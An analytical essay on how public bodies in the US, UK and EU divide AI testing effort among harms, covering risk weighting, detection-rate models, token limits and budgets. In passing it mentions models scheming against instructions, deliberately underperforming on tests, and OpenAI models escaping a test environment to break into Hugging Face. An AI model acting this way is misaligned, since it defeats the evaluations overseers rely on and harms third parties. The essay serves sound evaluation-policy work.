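In polls from the time of the first EPA exercise, the public ranked chemical waste near the top of its environmental concerns and indoor air pollution near the bottom. This ranking probably differed from the experts' partly because the public lacked information. The public may also have been considering questions of fairness that the experts had deliberately set aside, such as whether people had chosen to run a risk and who benefited from it. Expertise in toxicology doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much those questions should matter.

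Public deliberation is meant to separate ignorance from disagreement about values. A panel of ordinary citizens and affected groups hears the evidence, questions specialists and discusses the choices before giving its view. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to use public input, including panels with members from many affected groups, when setting limits for harms such as discrimination. They note that organisations have few good methods for involving the public and seldom use the ones they have.

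A panel could meet once a year to consider how much weight to give a death, a stolen sum of money or an unfair refusal of a job. It could not meet for every new model, because testers may have only days. After the panel met, specialists would estimate how likely each harm is and how well the tests work. If panel members still disagreed, the testing body could use the range of their answers to see which parts of its plan depend on the disputed weights.

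### Adding risks together

A regulator may also need to judge whether a model's combined risks are acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers' safety frameworks usually judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to combine them. Older industries sometimes combine risks in a weighted sum. Another approach, "globally at least equivalent", lets an operator accept one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction in another. Under this approach, an AI developer could offset more discrimination with better protection against pathogens, though the people discriminated against might see little of the benefit.

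The paper identifies two main obstacles to adding up harms reliably: analysts can measure some harms much better than others, and the harms depend on one another. It asks what criteria should govern the total given these obstacles, and whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. It deliberately proposes no solution.

Dependence between risks can matter even when it leaves the expected loss unchanged. Suppose that two attacks would each kill 1,000 people, and each has a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000. On the invented scale above, each is at half its limit. But if both would happen whenever criminals broke one particular safeguard, they would be a single disaster with 2,000 deaths. The limit for 2,000 deaths is 1 in 40,000, so the combined risk is at twice its limit. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths a year either way, so a planner who only added up expected losses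 would miss this strong reason to test the shared safeguard.

### Documented harms and possible catastrophes

Agencies are often drawn to harms they can measure. Morgenstern reports a complaint that the EPA paid too little attention to ecosystems as it became better at calculating effects on human health. A testing body could make the same mistake by favouring harms for which its tests give clear scores. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different fields or divide resources.

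There is a strong argument for giving priority to documented harms. Their victims are real, and evidence can correct a mistaken estimate. Hardly any evidence could show whether an unprecedented catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening or a one-in-a-million chance. Yet the expected loss is eight deaths in the first case and 8,000 in the second, so whoever imagined the worst disaster could end up controlling the budget.

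Defenders of work on catastrophes can reply that devoting no resources to these harms also requires guessing that their probability is negligible. Their best argument is that nobody can learn by trial and error from an irreversible disaster. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Global warming is a good precedent for acting early. In 1987, EPA's experts ranked it high for ecological and welfare effects, while the public ranked it low and the agency was doing little about it.

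Global warming had a known physical cause, and scientists could measure the build-up of carbon dioxide. Some imagined catastrophes lack comparable support.

The disagreement is partly about measurement, but present harms can be hard to measure too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination is difficult to express in clear estimates, while loss of control lacks relevant historical data. If regulators funded only what testers can measure well, they could exclude both.

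A sensible compromise is to base a possible catastrophe's share of the budget on evidence, without requiring that the catastrophe has already happened. People who want tests for it should be able to describe the steps that lead to the harm and name a test result that would change their minds. Until they can, the catastrophe should get only the small minimum share set aside for grave harms that lack good tests. Its share can grow as the evidence improves. A testing body can also regard discrimination as a grave harm and still spend few days testing for it before release, because employment regulators can examine how companies actually use a model. This is fair only if those regulators have the money to do so.

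### When reducing one risk raises another

Safety measures can also cause harm. John Graham (Tengs's co-author) and Jonathan Wiener examined these risk-risk trade-offs in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They distinguished the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which it increases. For example, Morgenstern writes that some of EPA's laws required controls that moved pollution from one part of the environment to another.

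Giving outside testers deeper access to a model involves a similar trade-off. It reduces the target risk of missing a danger but increases the countervailing risk that someone steals or misuses the model. Ziosi and colleagues say it is still unclear how to balance the two.

Suppose that deeper access raises the chance of finding a danger from 50% to 70%, and that finding it would avert 100 units of expected harm. The access then reduces expected harm by 20 units. If it also adds a 1% chance of a theft that would cause 1,000 units of harm, it adds 10 units of expected harm, so it is still worthwhile. It would do more harm than good if the added chance of theft were above 2%.

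A secure facility where testers could examine the model without being able to copy it might reduce both risks. If it cut the added chance of theft to 0.2%, the expected harm would fall from 10 units to 2. But engineers would have to build and supervise the facility, which would take time away from preparing other tests.

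## How much detection does testing effort buy?

The equal-marginal-value rule needs an estimate of how quickly testing finds a danger. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model that relates the quality of a set of tests to the chance of noticing a dangerous AI system. In the model, that chance depends a good deal on which levels of danger the tests cover. The model leaves out how much compute the testers let the AI system use during a test, a factor that measurements from 2026 add.

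### From single tests to a chance of detection

Bova and colleagues place every dangerous ability on one scale, y, which runs from harmless to most severe. An AI system has a true level of danger that testers can't see. Each test checks for danger at some level, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which they find any. If they find one ability at level 3, another at level 6 and nothing higher, their estimate is 6. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because Bova and colleagues assume that tests never detect an ability above the system's true level.

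Test sensitivity, written r(y), is how readily the tests around level y reveal a danger that a system really has. If sensitivity is 0.5 per unit, the tests covering a slice of the scale one-tenth of a unit wide have about a 5% chance of finding something and a 95% chance of finding nothing. For the estimate to end up at y or below, the tests must find nothing in any slice between y and the true level. Multiplying the chances of a miss across ever thinner slices gives

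F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from y to the true level of danger, and F(y) is the probability that the estimate is y or lower.

Suppose a system's true danger is 10 and regulators want to know whether it has passed a threshold of 8. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the integral of sensitivity from 8 to 10 is 1. The chance of missing the crossing is exp(−1), or 37%, so the chance of detecting it is 63%. Doubling the sensitivity raises the chance of detection to 86%, and tripling it to 95%. The first 0.5 of sensitivity adds 63 percentage points, the second 23 and the third only 9.

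The returns diminish as they do in the formula for dividing a search effort, because Bova and colleagues assume that sensitivity rises in proportion to the resources spent on it. But in their model, the value of the effort also depends on how far the system has gone past the threshold. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 would detect a system at 8.5 only 22% of the time, and a system at 14 95% of the time. A regulator who wanted a 95% chance of an alarm by the time a system reached the dangerous level of 8 would have to set the alarm at level 2, or at level 5 if the tests were twice as sensitive. An alarm set that low would also go off for many systems far below the dangerous level.

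Bova and colleagues judge a set of tests mainly by its bias and delay. Bias is the average estimate minus the true danger. In the example, the average estimate is about 8, so the tests understate the danger by about 2, or by about 1 with twice the sensitivity. Delay is how long AI progress continues between a system crossing the threshold and testers noticing. If danger rises by one unit with each new generation of AI, testers in the example notice about two generations late on average, or one generation late with twice the sensitivity. Repeating the same tests on the same system doesn't help, because the model assumes they would give the same results.

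Gaps in coverage can do more damage than you would expect from the average sensitivity. In Bova and colleagues' illustrative scenarios below, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per step until it reaches 10.

| Test sensitivity | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay if testers do notice, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Almost none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
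| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.27 |

The delay in the last row looks shorter than in the second only because it excludes cases in which nobody ever notices the crossing. If regulators moved the threshold to a level where tests were already sparse, testers would miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, even with the better of the two incomplete test sets.

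### Building tests ahead of the AI systems

A testing body builds its tests over several years while AI systems keep improving. If it knew exactly how dangerous the next system would be, it could put all its resources into tests at that level and just below. Bova and colleagues simulated what happens when it doesn't know.

If the body spends only on dangers close to the current frontier, it understates the danger by a steadily growing amount. The testers decide where to build new tests by extrapolating from their earlier estimates. Those estimates were too low, so the new tests are too low as well, and the errors accumulate. The testers are also slow to recognise a sudden acceleration, because they expect the old trend to continue.

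Spending only on tests for one distant threshold causes different problems. Testers can't see systems approaching the threshold, and officials may take the lack of findings as a sign of safety and cut the funding. When a test does show that a system has crossed it, the government has had no time to prepare. If officials set the threshold too high, harm can also occur before any system reaches it.

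Bova and colleagues therefore recommend that a body with a fixed budget in each period divide it between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They don't give a ratio. They also warn against delay, because a body that starts late has less time to reach the same sensitivity and knows less about where the danger is heading. In their simulation of competition between developers, generous early funding makes the tests accurate for a while. The funding for new tests then runs out, AI systems overtake the old tests, and the bias jumps just past the threshold. A good early record could mislead people into thinking they still understood the danger.

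Results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026 support the case for building tests well ahead of time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

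The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the simulation to "hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Zero Energy was still useful because it revealed a large jump in ability between models, but it can no longer show how much further the Astra models could go.

### What the model leaves out

The single scale is the most serious limitation for a regulator facing several harms. It can't show whether a level 6 danger in biology is worse than a level 7 danger in hacking, so it can't show which one the next tester should work on. Giving each harm its own scale would make the choice between harms explicit, but the formula doesn't help weigh one against another.

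Separate scales would also miss dangers that come from combinations of capabilities. Bova and colleagues think the greatest risks come from AI agents that can, for example, plan far ahead, deceive people and collude with other agents. They leave it to later research to work out how to link several estimates.

The model also assumes that tests never produce false alarms, though real tests can. A single detection sets the whole estimate, so the more tests a body runs, the more likely a false alarm will set it too high. Zero Energy has some features that could cause a false alarm, though it is not clearly one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the AI model a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra could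 not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A rule that always takes the highest detection would follow AISI's result and ignore Irregular's. It is more reasonable to treat Zero Energy as strong evidence about well-protected networks that nobody is watching, and as weaker evidence about networks with active defenders.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure. Bova and colleagues could not derive values of r(y) from evaluations by Apollo Research or by METR, another independent evaluator. Apollo had reported how often AI models schemed against their instructions, and METR had reported pass rates for 50 families of tasks. A pass rate doesn't measure how likely a test is to expose an ability that an AI system has. To measure that, researchers would need to try the test on systems whose abilities they already know.

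Finally, the formula multiplies the tests' chances of a miss, which assumes that the tests miss independently. A flaw shared by all the tests would break that assumption. AISI has warned that software bugs can stop an AI agent from solving tasks it could otherwise solve, and that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much better the agent would do with more engineering work. An AI system could also fail many tests together because it deliberately underperformed or ran out of compute. Researchers have measured the problem of limited compute in some detail.

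### How a compute limit can make a capable model look safe

Testers usually limit how many tokens an AI agent can use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, a higher limit seldom changed the result much, because agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, found that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as hacking tests normally allowed. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

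The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding about 5 points. Another 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, so each extra token adds only about one twenty-fifth as much improvement at the higher limit as at the lower one. Even so, the average run at the 50-million limit cost only around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a testing body that is short of staff has little reason to economise on tokens.

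A low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough, since AISI describes the longest task in its set as taking 12 hours. The higher limit also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster. A body that tests with a low limit may therefore underestimate how far ahead it needs to build.

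Suppose that, in the earlier example, the compute limit makes every test for dangers above level 7 impossible to pass. Sensitivity above that level is then zero, so testers cannot discover that a system at level 10 has crossed the threshold of 8. Doubling the number of tests under the same limit would not help. If sensitivity is still 0.5 at lower levels, the average estimate falls from about 8 to about 5. A system with a true danger level of 7 would produce the same pattern of results.

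Testers can often spot the problem by plotting the score against the compute used. If the score is still climbing at the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) treats a curve as nearly flat when the score rises by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The AI Security Institute is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks.

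It would at least help if testers always published the limit. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, reporting that with up to 100 million tokens the model reached, on average, step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones.

Researchers disagree about whether extra compute eventually stops helping. In AISI's tests of seven models on two simulated attacks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance levelled off for models from every period it examined, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. These findings are compatible if recent models level off somewhere beyond 100 million tokens on long attacks. Testers may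 therefore be able to limit their token budgets, but they need to raise the limit as new models come out.

### The cost of running a test and the cost of building it

Zero Energy was cheap to run. According to Constantin, the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and the fastest cost about $50. The median for GPT-6 Astra was $429 and 42.6 hours. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times, so its bill for using the model was probably around $2,000.

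Building the simulation took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI has not said how many people worked on it, but even two specialists at $10,000 a month each would have cost $100,000, about 50 times as much as the runs.

Newer models sometimes make a test cheaper to run, as GPT-6.2 Astra did here, and prices vary greatly between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Giving each model the same number of tokens therefore means spending very different amounts on them. A criminal with $85 could buy about seven billion tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it is unclear how much the extra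 tokens would help, since that model did poorly with 100 million.

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token limit is so low that almost every attempt fails. It falls as the limit rises, then goes up again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI suggests finding the limit that minimizes it. That limit is a good guide to what an ordinary criminal might spend, but a state-backed group could afford to spend much more. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to look at results for both low budgets, which show what people with few resources could do, and high budgets, which show what well-funded attackers could do.

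A test's cost per model depends on how long the test stays useful. A $100,000 simulation costs $10,000 per model if it is informative for ten models, but $50,000 if it is informative for only two. AISI's shorter hacking tasks have already stopped being informative for some leading models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of these tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

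Tests that have become too easy can hide large differences between models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol look similar on Irregular's simulated network attacks, where they scored 100% and 94%. On the harder Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Easy tests remain useful for weaker models, including open-weight models that are catching up. For the strongest models, a testing body would probably learn more by starting work on its next hard simulation than by running the old tests more often.

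Work on a simulation has to start early, because one that takes five months to build may well be used to test a model that came out after the work began. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out three months after Opus 4.5, according to the release dates that McFadyen and colleagues list.

### Comparing results across harms

Extra compute improves scores far more on some subjects than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the token limits that published tests typically use with much higher ones. The table shows four of their seven sets of tasks.

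| Subject | Token limit, typical and raised | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would therefore understate hacking ability but barely change the medical score. A regulator comparing the two scores could conclude that hacking was the smaller danger and move testers away from it, even though the limit caused part of the difference.

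Compute may still matter for biological weapons despite the flat medical scores. HealthBench tests medical knowledge and reasoning without any software tools, and none of the seven sets of tasks measures help with making a pathogen. The AI Security Institute thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. An agent that designs molecules with specialist software might be able to check some of its work too, so its scores might not level off as early as those on HealthBench.

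A score that stays flat with one kind of added effort may rise with another. Giving models more tokens did little for their HealthBench scores, but letting them submit several answers raised the scores by about 14 points. That gain is based on the best answer each model gave. McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so someone who couldn't recognise the good answer would benefit less.

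Feedback causes a similar problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 25 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and about 9 when they didn't. A hacker can tell almost at once whether an attack worked, while a novice following a laboratory protocol may wait days for a result. Giving models the same feedback in hacking and laboratory tests would make the tests look comparable but exaggerate what the novice could do.

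Testers should compare harms only after giving each test enough of its limiting resource that adding more would change the result little. That resource might be compute for a hacking test or participants for a study of novices in a laboratory. If testers can't get enough of it, they should report the result as a lower bound and say what they ran short of.

The planner can use the slope of each curve to estimate roughly how much more effort would improve detection. If the last $1,000 of compute raised the hacking score by 5 points and the biology score by none, the next $1,000 should probably go to hacking. The next specialist might still be more useful in biology, since a new biologist might design a test that exposes a danger existing tests can't detect at any budget.

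## How do governments divide their testing capacity now?

The United Kingdom has the best-funded public testers, and the European Union has the strongest legal powers. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, but the US government reveals little about its testing. Of the three, only the EU has published how it divides money among harms, and its figures cover only outside contracts.

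| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | A small centre in the Commerce Department, plus the National Security Agency for hacking | AI Security Institute | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Known funding | $10 million a year for the centre | About $80 million a year | €9.08 million in outside contracts |
| Known staff | Unclear; no permanent leader | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | 36 in the evaluation unit |
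| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it and impose fines |
| Split among harms | Unpublished | Unpublished | Published for the contracts |

### The American centre

The US centre for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). If a specialist costs $10,000 a month, this budget would pay for about 83 people and leave nothing for compute or secure test environments.

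The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. One director lasted days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now also its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. It had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July.

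The centre has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The federal government has since adopted the term, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

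The names give little indication of which harms the centre tests for. Its known work includes the hacking tests of Kimi K3 and a contract with SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, for biological tests. It has not published how it divides its $10 million between hacking and biological tests.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

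### The August 2026 framework

The centre's budget may not reflect how much testing the US government does, because national security agencies now have their own programme, which Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. In early August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the framework, the measures the framework would use or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

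More is known about the executive order behind the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a process with three steps:

1. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
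3. The government asks participating developers for access to each covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order has no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The second step also divides testing effort among models by hacking ability alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen might never become a covered model. CAISSI could still test it, but with far less money than the British institute has.

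The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities, but their review would take extra time.

Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on tests the developer had seen. Secrecy about the budget is harder to justify. The NSA may be spending more on AI testing than the whole British institute does, or very little, so the one-to-eight comparison holds only for the civilian centre.

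### The British institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Eight times the American centre's funding would be about $80 million (£60 million) a year. In 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. It also advertised priority access to government-funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, although that figure covers national facilities that other researchers also use.

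The institute does not appear to have published how it divides its money, staff or compute among harms. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Cyberattacks and biological misuse are central to the institute's tests of models before release, but it has also run large experiments on how AI models persuade people.

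The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has paid for outside advice on how the institute judges risks. Its contract notice, *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, lists a price of about £64,000, roughly a thousandth of the institute's annual budget.

In October 2026 the government announced a large increase in funding (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute will receive an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of its existing budget. Testing may be slow to increase, because the institute's staff are already under strain. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, writes that several had reportedly taken sick leave because of stress.

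In the same package, the government divides money between testing and defence. A biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, the largest sum for any single programme, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). A centre for software vulnerabilities gets £70 million and a "National Cyber Shield" gets £60 million. With the institute's £120 million, these make up the £415 million of security spending counted in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

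The testers therefore get 29% of the security money, and most of the rest goes to defences against two particular harms. This division could be sensible, because if a model turns out to be good at finding flaws in hospital software, Britain needs people who can help hospitals fix those flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources to a new laboratory within the biosecurity initiative. Britain already relies on both companies for voluntary access to their models, and will now also rely on them for part of its biological defences. That could make ministers more reluctant to confront either company over a bad test result. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

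### The European Union's contracts

The EU's AI Office has fewer testers but can compel developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Act has allowed it to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to do so, order a developer to correct problems, and impose fines. These can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

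The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

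The office supplemented its staff with contractors hired through a 2025 tender. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth pays for software and cloud support to test AI agents across all five types. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post by an adviser on EU procurement, lists the value of each lot.

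| Lot | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyberattack | €2.0 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Shared software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

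The values add up to €9,080,000, the total given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. In a July 2025 notice, the European Commission estimated the total at €9.33 million. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the final contracts may be worth less than these amounts.

The EU's split is closer to equal shares than to a worst-case rule, since the largest of the five risk lots is only 1.7 times the smallest. This protects the EU against a bad estimate of any one harm, but it may spread the money too thinly. The contract for the first lot lasts three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If the other contracts do too, each of the two smallest lots is worth €400,000 a year, enough for perhaps three or four specialists. The contractors must run workshops on how harm might happen, propose thresholds, build private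 tests, adapt public ones, write a standard procedure and brief the office on new developments. The office can also order extra work, such as expert red teaming or an uplift study, and one large uplift study could use up much of a small lot.

The sixth lot gives the shared software its own budget, so the software doesn't depend on one of the five risk teams agreeing to pay for it on the others' behalf.

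The lots are less well suited to surprises. The office can order extra work within each lot, which works like a small reserve for that lot alone. If hacking ability suddenly improved, the office could order more work from the cyber contractor, but the structure gives it no obvious way to use money set aside for manipulation. The Commission also chose the shares in 2025, before the rapid improvement in hacking that the British institute measured in 2026.

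Of the three, only the EU pays specifically for tests of discrimination. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, will develop the risk models and tests. But the authorities that would examine how employers and banks actually use a model may not be ready. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for supervising the market. The EU has also postponed its rules for many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, until December 2027. Until then, a €1.2 million contract for testing general-purpose models can't make up for the missing inspections.

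### Who gets a model first

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new American models before the British institute did, Koopman reports. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico had broken the story a day earlier and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

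A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with allies, a reasonable concern when a model might find unknown flaws in government software. The official also described this order of access as existing policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. That could fit the policy if American agencies had finished with the model first.

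Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying access was initially limited to American organisations. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Developers could again share models with the institute before release.

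The order of access matters because time before release is short. Suppose a developer allows 30 days for outside testing. If both governments test at once, each has 30 days. If the Americans go first and take 20, the British have 10, which is enough for quick automated tests but probably not for a long attack simulation or a panel of biologists. If the Americans take all 30, the British can test only after release. A foreign government can therefore remove most of the institute's useful capacity without cutting its budget.

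### Should the three test the same things?

All three governments test for cyberattack. All three also work on biological risks, though in the US the poorly funded civilian centre does this. The EU and Britain both work on manipulation, and only the EU has a dedicated budget for work on discrimination. Some of this overlap looks wasteful. If the countries divided the harms to test for among themselves, they would not each have to prepare the same kinds of test.

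In an invented example, two countries each have 5 units of effort to test for two equally serious harms. Test sensitivity is 0.2 for both harms, and each country must spend half a unit preparing to test each harm it covers. If both countries cover both harms, each harm gets a total of 4 units after preparation, and together the countries have a 55% chance of finding a real danger of either kind. If each country covers a different harm, each harm gets 4.5 units and the chance rises to 59%.

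This advantage depends on the countries sharing their results. Without the other's results, a country that covers both harms has a 33% chance of finding each danger. A country that specialises has a 59% chance of finding one and no chance of finding the other, an average of about 30%. In this example, specialising is the better choice only if each country expects to receive the other's results more than about 44% of the time.

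Britain would take a risk if it left testing for hacking to the Americans on these terms. The NSA's tests are classified, and CAISSI has stopped publishing. Allies may exchange results privately, and the joint work on Kimi K3 shows that the two bodies can cooperate. But the request in September interrupted British access to new models with almost no notice, and the next dispute could interrupt the exchange of results too.

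The example leaves out one benefit of duplication, which is that a second body may notice a danger the first missed if its tests don't share the same flaw. Hiring the same contractor makes this less likely. SecureBio built biological tests for the American centre and now belongs to the consortium building them for the EU. Its experience should reduce preparation costs and improve the tests. But if it has misunderstood how a novice might use a model to make a pathogen, both governments could miss the same danger.

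Countries could also specialise by task instead of by type of harm. Britain has the experienced testers and the EU can restrict a model's availability, so a British result might avert more harm if it prompted the EU to act. But developers give Britain access voluntarily, and they might stop if its findings led to European fines. The EU could avoid this by using a British warning only as a reason to demand access and run its own test. It would then need enough skilled staff to repeat the most important British tests, so some duplication of cyber and biology testing is probably worth funding.

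### What explains the choices?

Recent incidents explain when governments made some decisions better than they explain which harms governments chose. Trump ordered the hacking framework in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the EU had already made cyberattack its largest lot in 2025. After the summer's incidents, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and Britain increased its spending. The incidents had involved hacking, but the largest British programme was for biosecurity.

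National security best explains the American framework. The NSA's director decides which models it covers, the tests are classified, and the first companies to benefit run critical infrastructure. Severity alone would not explain it, because a framework built around the worst possible harms would surely have included biological weapons. Britain's decision to leave out bias and add a team on crime also reflects a security agenda, though its research on persuasion fits that agenda less well.

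Hacking is also unusually easy to test. A model either gets into the target computer or doesn't, and testers can often check the result automatically. This may help explain why all three governments test for it. But ease of testing can't explain the EU's whole list, since loss of control is much harder to test and the EU gave it as much money as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

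Severity best fits the EU's choices, since the three largest lots went to the three risks that could plausibly kill the most people. The EU's legal duties matter too. According to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that the law covers, so its office could hardly have allocated nothing to discrimination.

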